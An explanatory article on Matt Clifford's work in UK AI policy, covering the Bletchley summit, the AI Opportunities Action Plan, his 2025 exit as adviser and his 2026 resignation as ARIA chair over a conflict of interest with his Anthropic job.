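# Matt Clifford's 2025 departure as UK AI adviser and his record in AI policy

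## What did Matt Clifford do for the British government?

Matt Clifford is a British technology investor who worked on artificial intelligence policy for two prime ministers, the Conservative Rishi Sunak and Labour's Keir Starmer. He prepared the AI Safety Summit for Sunak, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Under Starmer, he wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations that the government published on 13 January 2025, and then advised on carrying them out. According to UKTN's *DSIT appoints Entrepreneur First chief to lead AI safety summit* (2023), he had co-founded Entrepreneurs First in 2011. The investment firm helps individuals find a co-founder and start a company. According to his website, Clifford now leads international affairs at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models.

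His longest public post was at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. The government announced him as its first chair, and the American scientist and founder Ilan Gur as its first chief executive, in *Innovation heavyweights appointed to lead new Advanced Research and Invention Agency*. ARIA was legally established on 25 January 2023 with £800 million to spend up to 2025/26, according to the UK government's *Letter to Chair of BEIS Select Committee*. It is modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency. Scientists become programme directors, with wide freedom to choose projects and few people able to veto them. In a 2024 ChinaTalk interview, *Matt Clifford*, he argued that academic careers reward frequent publication, so researchers avoid long projects that may yield nothing to publish, and that ARIA exists partly to fund such projects.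 He put ARIA's share of public research spending at about 1 per cent.

The UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, a register last updated in February 2025, gives exact dates for four AI posts. The table also includes his role at ARIA, with a starting date from a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, and his early work on the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the register does not list.

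| Dates | Post or task | His part | Others responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 15 August 2022 | Chair of ARIA | Chaired the board | Ilan Gur, chief executive |
| Spring 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | Helped design it | Ian Hogarth, chair from June 2023 |
| 1 August to 2 November 2023 | Prime Minister's Representative to the AI Safety Summit | Jointly led preparations and negotiations | Jonathan Black, joint representative; Henry de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser |
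| From 3 November 2023 | AI Safety Institute advisory board | Advised, as vice-chair | Ian Hogarth and Ollie Ilott, who had built up the Taskforce |
| 22 July to 3 September 2024 | Lead Reviewer of the Action Plan | Led the review and wrote the plan | Peter Kyle, who commissioned it, and his officials |
| 13 January to end of July 2025 | AI Opportunities Adviser | Advised ministers | Keir Starmer and Peter Kyle, to whom he reported |

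The register lists his last post as running for a full year, to 12 January 2026, but TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025) reported at the time that he left early. Although his earlier appointment formally ended in September 2024, footnotes in the Action Plan cite pages consulted as late as 3 December, so someone was still working on the text three months later.

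### The Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute

In April 2023 Sunak's government committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, a team to study the general-purpose AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. It copied the Covid-era Vaccine Taskforce, whose chair had delegated authority and could move quickly. The claim that Clifford led the design work rests on his own word, on his website. TIME said only that he "helped design" it, and Clifford spoke to ChinaTalk of "helping to set up" the institute that followed.

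Other people ran the team. Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June, as the government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then had only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. The UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), Hogarth's progress report of 7 September, states that Ilott had arrived from Downing Street as director and that the Oxford academic Yarin Gal had agreed to direct research. Hogarth also used the report to rename the Taskforce and announce Clifford as vice-chair of its expert advisory board, whose members included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

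At the Bletchley summit, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and researches how to test them. Emran Mian, the DSIT official in charge, made the case for it to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said that companies rushing to market should not evaluate their own models, and that public money would achieve a lot because the science of evaluation was so young. The institute had £100 million over two financial years and a promise of the same level of funding until the end of the decade. Clifford said he was not going to work there himself because he had shareholders who were "patient, but not infinitely patient".

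### What he negotiated at Bletchley

The government named Clifford and Jonathan Black as joint representatives on 10 August 2023, in *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations*. Clifford spent about ten weeks in the role. Black was a career official who had already been Britain's chief negotiator at the G7 and G20. Henry de Zoete was senior to both. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* credits him with leading the British approach to AI, including the summit and the creation of AISI.

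Clifford argued for holding a summit in *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, an article in The House. He said that developers were about to invest perhaps a hundred times more in the next generation of models, and that not even the developers could predict what those models would be able to do. Governments had an obvious interest in finding out but lacked the staff and equipment to do so.

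Two main agreements came out of the meeting. All the governments present signed the first, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The UK government (2023) counted 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. The signatories described "frontier" AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, along with some dangerous narrow systems. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in each country. Clifford told the MPs that the declaration was a communiqué and created no formal obligations.

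A smaller group reached the second agreement, on testing models, in a session that Sunak chaired on the second day. Ten countries and the EU took part, along with nine companies by Clifford's count (the official list has ten because it names Google and Google DeepMind separately). Clifford told the committee that the companies had undertaken to work with governments on testing before they released their next models. The published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is looser. The participants recognised the importance of collaborating on tests and agreed that testing should happen both before and after deployment. Governments planned to invest in their own capacity and to share results where they safely could. The text did not commit any company to hand over a particular model or to hold back a release until testers had finished. Clifford acknowledged that the companies could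 in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already promised that summer to give the Taskforce access to their models. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that, under contracts still being negotiated, officials would test a model in the form the public would get, and the company would not use the testers' inputs to train later versions. Britain had not asked for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, because he thought this kind of testing did not need them.

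Clifford told ChinaTalk that the worldwide layer of this diplomacy was "thin", as he had always expected, while the layer among Western governments and their allies was "quite thick and getting thicker". China was part of only the worldwide layer. It signed the declaration and joined the talks that the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired on the second day, but did not take part in Sunak's session on testing. Clifford denied that this reflected a quarrel. He told MPs that Chinese and Western AI companies had no customers in each other's markets, and that Britain did not co-operate with Beijing on security closely enough to share such intrusive tests.

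Inviting China was contentious. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) notes that Britain had barred Huawei from its 5G network, and that in 2022 the heads of the British and American security services had jointly warned about China's growing technical capabilities. Clifford conceded that the invitation was unpopular even in Sunak's own party, but argued that a global conversation about AI governance would lack credibility without China. He also thought the timing was good, because American export controls on chips appeared to be working in the autumn of 2023, and the Chinese felt behind and were willing to talk. A few months later their confidence had recovered, and he was unsure that even the thin text would still have been possible. He had also travelled to Beijing and found researchers there using the same list of risks as their Western counterparts, including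 models that copy themselves. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, objected that Bletchley was the easy case, since governments can easily agree that a new technology matters, and the hard part is setting limits. Clifford thought that was fair, but still saw value in getting words on paper that both sides could return to when relations were worse.

Ministers told the UK Parliament that the governments had also commissioned a "State of the Science" report from an expert panel under Bengio. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits. Asked what had been hardest to settle, Clifford listed open-source models, whether bias and unequal economic effects count as safety problems, and the division of the world into AI "makers" and AI "takers". The terms "makers" and "takers" were central to his Action Plan fourteen months later.

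### How the Action Plan works

Peter Kyle, the new Labour technology secretary, commissioned the AI Opportunities Action Plan on 26 July 2024 (*AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*). Under the terms of reference (UK government, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2024), Clifford led the work and reported to Kyle, while DSIT officials supported him and helped identify conflicts of interest. The finished plan (UK government, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2025) is written in the first person, in Clifford's voice.

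Clifford described spending money on AI as an asymmetric bet. If AI progress continues, a country without a stake in the technology will leave the important decisions to others. If progress slows, the data centres and skilled people will still be useful. He judged the risk of doing too little to be much greater than the risk of doing too much, but did not quantify either. Some of his figures for the benefits are weakly supported. His estimate that adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030 comes from a report on Google's impact in Britain, and the claim that AI assistants save employees up to a fifth of their time comes from interviews with business leaders.

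The plan has three parts: foundations (recommendations 1 to 30), adoption (31 to 49), and home-grown AI companies (a single recommendation).

Clifford wanted the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers for researchers and small firms, to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. He expected each pound spent on chips to buy eight times as much computation by then, so the cost would rise by much less than twenty times. He wanted independent programme directors, like those at ARIA, to give large blocks of computing time to a few projects of national importance. The target was modest compared with his forecast that the computing power behind frontier models would grow at a rate similar to that of the previous five years, when it rose 10,000-fold. He intended publicly controlled capacity to be the smallest part of the national total, with the rest coming from private data centres in Britain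 and agreements with allies.

To attract private data centre developers, the government would designate **AI Growth Zones**, where they would get faster planning decisions and quicker connections to clean power. Clifford pointed to former industrial towns and coastal Scotland as possible locations, and suggested Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as a pilot.

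**Data and copyright.** A National Data Library would open at least five valuable public datasets to researchers and companies, and the state would start collecting new data with AI in mind. Developers who came to Britain could get data and computing time together. Recommendation 24 was to reform the rules on text and data mining, the bulk copying of works for computer analysis, so that they are "at least as competitive as the EU". Clifford credited the EU with supporting AI developers while leaving rights holders in control of how their work is used. Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) notes that the government had already opened its own consultation on 17 December 2024.

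The second part of the plan covers how government should buy and use AI, following a sequence Clifford called "Scan, Pilot, Scale". Officials would track what AI can do, buy small trials through a light procedure, and then use central money to roll out whatever works across the public sector. Checks on a purchase would tighten as the sums grew, and the government would pay start-ups for each round of a competition they survived. Clifford also wanted the public sector to pay AI specialists at least 75 per cent of private rates.

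Recommendation 50 was to create a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, which could invest in AI companies, form joint ventures, and offer companies computing power, data and help recruiting from abroad. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how frontier AI is governed. Clifford cited the state-led industrial policy of Japan and Singapore in the 1960s as a precedent, and argued that the market alone would not pay for a challenger to the leading companies.

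On safety, he asked the government to keep funding and expanding AISI, and to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models. Any such regulation should protect the trust and collaboration AISI had built up. For everything else, he favoured the existing British approach of having each sector's regulator handle AI. Regulators would get more money for AI expertise and would have to publish each year what they had done to enable innovation. If this approach failed, he suggested considering the most radical idea in the document, a central body with statutory power to license trials that override sector rules and to take on the liability for them.

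### What the government accepted

Lynch (2025), in *AI action plan*, reported that Starmer endorsed the plan on the day it was published and said he would take forward all 50 recommendations. The UK government was slightly more guarded in its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). In the response's table, it marked 47 recommendations "Agree" and two "Partially agree". Those two called for a licensed training set of British media and easier visas for graduates of leading foreign AI institutions. The government gave neither answer to the copyright recommendation, noting only that it had launched a consultation.

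The government's "agree" responses ranged from full acceptance to weaker commitments. Ministers accepted the twentyfold target outright and chose Culham for the first AI Growth Zone, subject to finding a private partner, with 100 megawatts of capacity at first and perhaps 500 later. They said they intended to put AISI on a statutory footing and would consult on legislation for the most powerful models. In the UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025), Kyle promised a sovereign AI team with the agility of the Vaccine Taskforce. Clifford had asked for a ten-year commitment to invest in infrastructure, but the government offered a ten-year "roadmap". He had wanted to require annual reports from all regulators, but departments would "request" them from regulators with significant AI activities. The government also left out his pay benchmark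 in its reply on hiring specialists, and the central licensing body in its reply on regulators.

On the same day, the government made Clifford the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, an unpaid post. The UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025) lists his duties as advising ministers on carrying out the plan, on attracting talent and on sovereign AI, and acting as an ambassador to leading AI companies. He brought together a team across Downing Street and DSIT and worked with DSIT's AI Opportunities Unit, which tracked progress for Kyle. Ministers kept control of decisions and budgets.

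## Why did he leave Downing Street in 2025 and ARIA in 2026?

Clifford left Downing Street for family reasons, and his departure prompted some speculation but little argument. He later gave up the chair of ARIA because he had taken a job at Anthropic. He did so after five days of criticism over whether one person could chair a public research funder and work full-time for an AI company.

### The first exit

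Clifford announced in June 2025 that he would step down as AI Opportunities Adviser at the end of July. He remained chair of ARIA and of Entrepreneurs First.

Reports differ on how long he had served. Nugent (2025), in *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister’s advisor on AI*, counted six months from his appointment in January. Clifford spoke of a year-long "tour of duty", according to Hersey (2025), in *UK prime minister’s national AI blueprint advisor Matt Clifford steps down*. He was evidently counting from July 2024, when Peter Kyle commissioned the Action Plan. Research Live's *Government’s AI adviser to depart for personal reasons* likewise described "a year in post", although he had held the adviser's title for only about half that time. By either count, he left before the appointment was due to end.

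Hersey noted that people were speculating about his reasons. None of the coverage points to a policy dispute, and one seems unlikely. The government had just committed £2 billion to his plan in its spending review. Ministers sided with the technology sector against the creative industries on copyright, the most contentious part of the plan. According to The Stack, Clifford praised Keir Starmer and Kyle for their "enormous personal investment" in the AI agenda, though this is weaker evidence than the funding because departing advisers usually say such things. He also stayed for another five weeks and said he was "extremely ambitious" about what he could get done in that time.

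### An investor advising on AI

Some critics had objected to Clifford's role because he was a technology investor advising on technology policy. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who belongs to no party and was campaigning against the proposed copyright changes, criticised the government for taking guidance from advisers with links to the tech sector, as reported in The Guardian's *Keir Starmer’s AI tsar to step down after six months in role* (2025). Unnamed sources told the newspaper Clifford had agreed that, while he worked for the government, he would not buy or sell stakes in companies he part-owned or take part in Entrepreneurs First's decisions on new investments.

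He also had to declare his interests. Clifford was a "ministerial direct appointee", meaning the technology secretary had appointed him personally, and he was subject to the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies. The code requires appointees to declare any private interest, their own or a close relative's, that might conflict with their public duties or appear to. The government first published his declaration on 10 October 2024, five weeks after his appointment as the plan's lead reviewer had formally ended. It updated the page when he became adviser, and again on 24 February 2025 to record that he had disposed of his shares in Faculty Science Ltd, a British AI company.

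Giving up the Faculty shares went further than the promise not to trade. An adviser who only promises not to trade cannot profit by timing a sale, but he still owns companies whose value may rise if ministers take his advice. Neither measure fully answers Kidron's complaint about whose outlook was shaping policy, because an investor who sells his shares still has an investor's outlook.

### Who took over

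The government had no successor ready when Clifford announced his departure. The Stack reported that Maria Luciana, an AI researcher at Cambridge, called him the "public face of UK AI globally" and said his exit had exposed "just how fragile the current architecture is".

The government then gave the job to Jade Leung, chief technology officer of AISI. She kept that post and divided her time between the institute and Downing Street, reporting to Starmer and Kyle as Clifford had. Unlike Clifford, an investor from outside government, she was already working on AI inside it. She too had ties to the industry, having worked on governance and policy at OpenAI between 2021 and 2023, according to TechRound.

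Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, gave AI policy a much larger team. On 24 July, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced an AI Taskforce, separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser and science minister, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads its work and attends Cabinet. The unit directs the government's AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector, and responsibility for AISI moved to the same central office. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) names Ollie Ilott as the unit's director general. Ilott directed the original Taskforce in 2023, when Clifford was vice-chair of its advisory board.

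The separate post of adviser survived this reorganisation but is now probably vacant. Leung gave it up at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, and became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the new Taskforce. The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser "in due course" in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), but the government does not appear to have named one by early December.

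### The Anthropic job and the second exit

Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, according to a letter to MPs from McDonald (2026), the science minister. McDonald's department, the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, had become responsible for ARIA. In August, officials decided that they could reduce the conflicts of interest, actual or perceived, enough for Clifford to stay on as chair. They agreed safeguards with the department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior official. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and nobody was to use information he obtained at ARIA to the company's advantage. By his own account, Clifford also completed his first full term as chair that month, which would have been a natural time for a handover.

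Clifford's job at Anthropic became public on 2 September. As managing director of international affairs, he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America. The Stack reported that he would answer to Tino Cuéllar, the chief global affairs officer, in a policy and global affairs team of 70. The post was full-time, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, which was already an Anthropic customer. ARIA held a commercial licence with the company, as it did with other AI providers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026), which drew on reporting by Sifted.

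Two days later Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan with questions about AI safety and ARIA. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she wrote that Clifford's plan to keep chairing ARIA, which invests public money in research, much of it related to AI, created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what safeguards protected confidence in ARIA's independence, and what assessment officials had made before agreeing to the arrangement. She also asked how they would stop commercially valuable information from leaking, intentionally or otherwise, and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve.

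Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day. He wrote that he wanted to make sure the new job "doesn't become a distraction" from ARIA's work. Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, asked him to stay until 6 November so that the government could look for a replacement (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). Some accounts give a longer interim term, such as the six months in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026), but both Clifford and the minister gave the November date.

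McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September and set out a second group of safeguards for the interim period:

- Clifford should stay out of discussions and decisions, including those on funding and contracts, that could influence the AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefit Anthropic.
- He should not use information from ARIA to Anthropic's advantage, and should keep sensitive government information confidential. ARIA should also take care over how it shares sensitive information about Anthropic or the AI sector.
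- ARIA should give Anthropic no preferential treatment and agree no partnerships with it. Clifford should not handle papers about possible partnerships.
- He should not use his position as chair, or appear to use it, to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- He should consider whether any public position that Anthropic takes could conflict with his duties at ARIA, and raise concerns early.

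ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying these measures, and its chief executive had to brief the whole board. Most of the measures relied on Clifford to recognise a conflict and act on it. The ban on partnerships was firmer, because it applied whether or not he saw a conflict. McDonald did not answer Onwurah's last question, about when a conflict becomes too serious for recusal. He described the August assessment in a few sentences but did not explain why officials had approved the arrangement.

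### Did anyone force him out?

According to The Next Web, The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced Clifford to stand down. Clifford insisted that nobody had asked him to resign. He was replying on X to Tom Darling, who wrote the openDemocracy article and runs The New Contract, a group that campaigns for a fair transition to AI.

Both accounts may be true. Onwurah could embarrass the government but had no power to dismiss the chair of ARIA, and McDonald's letter records the resignation as Clifford's own decision. McDonald also kept defending the use of safeguards, which he would have had less reason to do if his department had lost faith in them and pushed Clifford out. But Clifford had planned to stay, and Anthropic had publicly defended that plan on 2 September. Over the next five days, criticism grew though the job had not changed, and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK research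 agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*, reported the resignation as following from that criticism. The most likely explanation is that Clifford concluded the arrangement was no longer worth defending before anyone in government told him so.

### The argument over the move

Darling's main objection was that ARIA holds confidential details of British companies, including what they are worth, and Anthropic might want to buy those companies. He thought it "completely untenable" for an Anthropic executive to chair the agency. By his count, Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups in 2026, including the biotech firm Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million. Recusal does not deal with this very well, because a chair who leaves the room for a decision still remembers what he has read about a company, and others cannot easily tell whether that knowledge later affects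 his advice to his employer.

Darling also accused Clifford of contradicting his own policy. The Action Plan had called for the state to back British AI companies so that the country would keep some bargaining power. Darling wrote in openDemocracy that those companies would now compete for public contracts with a lobbyist who had "the mobile phone number of every single senior politician and official who matters". In his view, Clifford had gained that access because he was supposed to champion British AI companies.

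Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that when someone takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a private company soon after leaving government, it can weaken the government's position if ministers later want to argue for caution. Kidron welcomed the resignation and said that rebuilding trust required a clear line between the interests of tech companies and those of citizens. The Next Web noted that the Guardian had listed the move alongside Rishi Sunak's roles at Anthropic and Microsoft and former chancellor George Osborne's work for OpenAI.

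Clifford defended joining Anthropic by arguing that no single company or government should decide how AI affects the world. He wrote that people in every country want "real agency" over the technology, and that Anthropic takes this seriously. Darling found this unconvincing, since founders trying to build companies in Britain would now find it harder. If Clifford can persuade Anthropic to give other countries more of a say, the move could serve the aim he pursued in government. Three months after he started the job, there is little public evidence either way.

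Some of the people Darling was speaking up for did not share his alarm. Dom Hallas, head of the Startup Coalition, the trade body for British tech start-ups, called the appointment "very exciting stuff" and joked that Clifford would keep Anthropic "the most British-coded major lab". Darling suspected that Clifford's influence as a funder had motivated some of the congratulations, because the people posting them still expected him to stay at ARIA.

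The case for recusal rested on the chair's limited role in individual contracts. Anthropic said that ARIA's executive, not its chair, decided on procurement and on spending within programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). It also said that Clifford had no involvement in, or sight of, its commercial discussions with ARIA. ARIA's executive handled those talks with outside lawyers, behind an "ethical wall", a set of rules that keeps information from people with a conflict. An ARIA spokesperson said that the department had formally reviewed the arrangement and agreed "robust mitigations". The Next Web found no evidence of impropriety by Clifford and noted that nobody had alleged any.

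This is a good answer on the licence, which is a single contract that other people can manage. ARIA's design also supports it, since programme directors have wide freedom to choose projects. It is less convincing on Darling's first objection. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, and Anthropic's interests now extend to fields such as biotechnology, so a conscientious chair would have had to withdraw from much of the agency's business or frequently judge which decisions posed a conflict. The safeguards for the interim period also reflect this difficulty, because they cover decisions that could affect the whole AI sector as well as those about Anthropic. Such an arrangement is manageable for two months but would have been much harder to sustain for a second full term.

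### Which rules applied to him?

Britain restricts the jobs that former ministers and Crown servants, such as civil servants and special advisers, may take after leaving office. Sunak had to seek advice under these Business Appointment Rules before he joined Anthropic as a part-time senior adviser. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) barred him from ever using privileged information from his time in office. For two years after leaving, he could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, use his contacts to influence policy in its favour, or advise it on government bids and contracts. He also could not initiate any contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf. He could advise on strategy, economics and geopolitics if this did not conflict with his work as prime minister. Sunak had described the job as internal and said he would give his pay to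 charity.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments gave similar advice to Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, who was joining Anthropic's external affairs team. Its *Advice Letter Liam Booth Smith External Affairs Anthropic* told him to avoid approaching ministers or officials about policy on the company's behalf.

It is unclear whether any such rules covered Clifford's time as adviser. He had not been a minister, and an unpaid direct appointee does not clearly count as a Crown servant. Neither Onwurah nor McDonald mentioned the Business Appointment Rules in their letters. McDonald cited only the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies, under which Clifford had declared his interests as adviser, and applied it to the ARIA post. By then the government had abolished the advisory committee and introduced a new system.

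Sunak's terms would have been awkward for Clifford, whose new job covers governments outside North America, including Britain's. The two-year ban on lobbying would have lasted until the end of July 2027. He could still have done most of the job, with colleagues handling the British side, as Anthropic had agreed to do in Sunak's case. There are reasons to treat an unpaid adviser more leniently than a prime minister, who sees far more secret information and makes the decisions himself. But the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments had taken some reassurance from the 14 months since Sunak last had access to official information. Clifford had left Downing Street 13 months earlier but was still in public office as chair of ARIA.

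Darling wants a statutory cooling-off period for anyone who moves from making policy to a company affected by it. McDonald promised something narrower, asking officials to consider how his department could strengthen its handling of conflicts of interest, but he set no deadline. That review does not appear to have reported by early December 2026. The government also does not appear to have announced a new chair of ARIA, a month after Clifford's interim term was due to end.

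## What has he said since about government and AI?

Since leaving Downing Street, Clifford has argued that stagnation is Britain's main problem, that British politics makes change too easy to block, and that rapid use of AI is the best way out. He made the economic case in an October 2025 speech. He gave a fuller version, with more on AI, to the broadcaster Amol Rajan in *Going for Growth*, a BBC interview released on 30 April 2026.

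He also presented a members-only series on AI with the former Conservative minister Rory Stewart for the podcast The Rest Is Politics. In *What If the AI Revolution Isn't Real?* (The Rest Is Politics, 2026), they asked the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan whether AI is just another slow-moving technology. On 5 March, *The Future of Warfare* (Campbell, 2026) announced a later episode on AI in war and Europe's dependence on American systems.

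### Stagnation as the main problem

Clifford gave his speech on 23 October 2025 at a London rally held by Looking for Growth, a campaign group that wants faster building and less regulation. The O2's programme, *LFG : Make or Break*, also lists Boris Johnson's former adviser Dominic Cummings, the Labour MP Chris Curtis and the Conservative MP Katie Lam. GB News called Clifford a co-founder of the group, but *Looking for Growth looks for a political consensus* (Croft, 2025) names Lawrence Newport as its founder.

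Much of the speech was a list of British discoveries and inventions, from gravity and vaccination to the railway and the National Health Service. *A speech that makes you proud to be British* (Pearce, 2025) reproduces the passage, which ends with the claim that Britain "created the modern world". Clifford credits this record to "permissionlessness", the freedom of ordinary people to try things without first asking anyone. He told Rajan that this freedom had deep roots in English common law, property rights and limited government. He thinks Britain has lost much of it through its own choices and could choose differently.

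He wants growth because a richer country can spend more on hospitals or policing, or its people can work less. He told the BBC that without growth, politicians cannot tell a believable story about how people's lives will improve.

Clifford says the speech has had well over a million views. Du Toit (2025) was sceptical of its message but found the speech "genuinely rousing". Martin (2025), in *Make Britain rich again*, admired its optimism but was wary of the group's enthusiasm for Cummings. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological disruption is inevitable, British prosperity is not* cites Clifford for the argument that Britain must be rich to keep its health service and welfare system, and blames institutions that reward officials for avoiding risk.

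### Do his numbers hold up?

Clifford told the BBC that British workers had gone 18 or 19 years without a pay rise. He said output per head would be £15,000 higher, a gap of more than 30 per cent, if the economy had kept growing at its rate before the 2008 financial crisis. An unofficial summary of the speech, Fixing Britain's *Make Britain Rich Again*, gives the figure as £16,000 a year.

The two halves of his claim are consistent. £15,000 is roughly 35 per cent of British output per head, which is a little over £40,000 a year. For a gap that large to open in 18 years, growth per head must have been about 1.7 percentage points a year below its old rate. That is plausible, since growth averaged around 2 per cent before the crisis and has been well under 1 per cent since.

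But the result depends heavily on assuming that the old rate could have continued. If the sustainable rate was only one percentage point higher than Britain's actual rate, the loss falls to about £8,000. The £15,000 is also output, which includes profits and money firms reinvest, so it is not the pay rise each worker missed. The phrase "17 years of zero growth" in *Fixing Britain* describes real wages better than the economy, which has grown slowly.

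Many others share the broader diagnosis. The Institute for Government's *How the centre of government can design better growth policy* (2026) says that real growth is much worse than it should be, even with demand under control, and that this is in many ways a harder problem than a slump in spending.

Clifford's target is growth of 3 per cent a year, which he says would make Britain three times richer by 2065. His arithmetic is right, since 40 years of 3 per cent growth would multiply income by about 3.3. That would leave Britain a little over twice as rich as growth of 1 per cent a year, which would raise income by about half. The result also depends on whether the 3 per cent is for the whole economy or per person. If it is for the whole economy and the population grows by 0.4 per cent a year, income per head would rise about 2.8 times. If it is per person, he is asking for four decades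 of considerably faster growth than Britain had before the crisis.

### Why refusing is easy

Clifford blames what he calls a "vetocracy", a system in which many people can stop a project and few can get one through. He argues that the people who lose from a change are visible and organised. A homeowner whose garden a new house would overlook can complain to the council and appear on local television. A teenager who will grow up in a box room because nobody built enough houses doesn't know she has lost anything, and no group speaks for her. Politicians therefore see people harmed by stagnation as statistics, unlike those harmed by change. He acknowledged that this is an old idea in political science.

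He saw the same thing in Downing Street, where he found it hard to get anything done "because everyone knows someone who will object". A senior political figure, whom he did not name, told him to avoid talking about growth because voters did not think it was for them.

Clifford thought Rajan's suggestion that modern states are too slow for modern technology was overblown. He separates state capacity, the government's ability to carry out a task, from its willingness to accept the burdens the task places on other people, and he is optimistic about capacity. He said AISI and ARIA move at least as fast as the best of the hundreds of start-ups he has invested in, and that their leaders would thrive in the private sector. He also mentioned national security and parts of the NHS.

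His main example of the second problem was Sizewell C, a nuclear power station planned in Suffolk, which he said had a 44,000-page environmental assessment. Officials are able to write a shorter one, but ministers have to decide to put up with the objections, and he thinks successive governments have shown by their actions that they will not. He said that if growth is really the first priority, ministers must be prepared to upset people with other priorities.

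This is a useful distinction, though his two best examples are imperfect evidence for it. He helped to set up AISI and was still chairing ARIA, so he was partly judging his own work. Both were also new bodies with few established interests to offend, and he praised Parliament for passing a very short Act that in effect lets ARIA do what it likes. The two examples show how fast officials can move once someone has removed the vetoes. Clifford conceded that neither body had done anything comparable to fixing the NHS.

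He was less careful about building safety. He said that new rules introduced after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people, added £100,000 to the cost of building every house without dealing with the fire's causes. He gave no source, and the strictest of those rules apply to tall blocks of flats.

### His review of the Action Plan

Rajan introduced the plan as "enacted in full". Clifford gave a more modest assessment. He said the government had done "actually pretty well" on the things it could do directly, and that the hardest parts were those that ran into the obstacles he had just described.

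He gave AI Growth Zones as the example and said Britain had the highest electricity prices in Europe. Rajan added that, after a meeting at the Treasury, an executive at a large AI company had told him power in France cost about a third as much. Clifford did not blame Starmer, who he said had strongly backed the policy. He had been similarly mild at the Bradford Science Festival the previous autumn. Highfield's *How Britain can harness the AI revolution* quotes him as saying there that government had made a lot of progress, "though maybe not quite as fast as I'd like".

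The review is fair but limited, and it is convenient for the plan's author because it attributes the failures to planning and energy policy. Those obstacles were well known when he wrote the plan, and the Growth Zones were supposed to get round them. Bennett School (2025), a Cambridge analysis of AI sovereignty, finds a different fault: the UK government pays for computing power and research without linking them to commitments by public bodies to buy and use the results.

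### Computing power and AI sovereignty

Clifford expects inference, the everyday running of trained AI models, to become one of the economy's most important inputs within ten years. He said some in the Treasury see no need for data centres in Britain, since the country can buy computing power on the world market. Britain will be able to buy inference abroad most of the time, he said, "right up until you can't". He compared the Treasury argument to the one Nick Clegg made, as deputy prime minister, against new nuclear stations that would not produce power until 2022. By that year Russia had invaded Ukraine and energy prices had soared.

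Six weeks later, in June 2026, the United States gave him an example when it issued an export order banning foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hazell (2026) writes in *UK Sovereign AI* that the company switched the models off for everyone rather than block only some customers. White House officials signalled that there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain, according to Koopman (2026) in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

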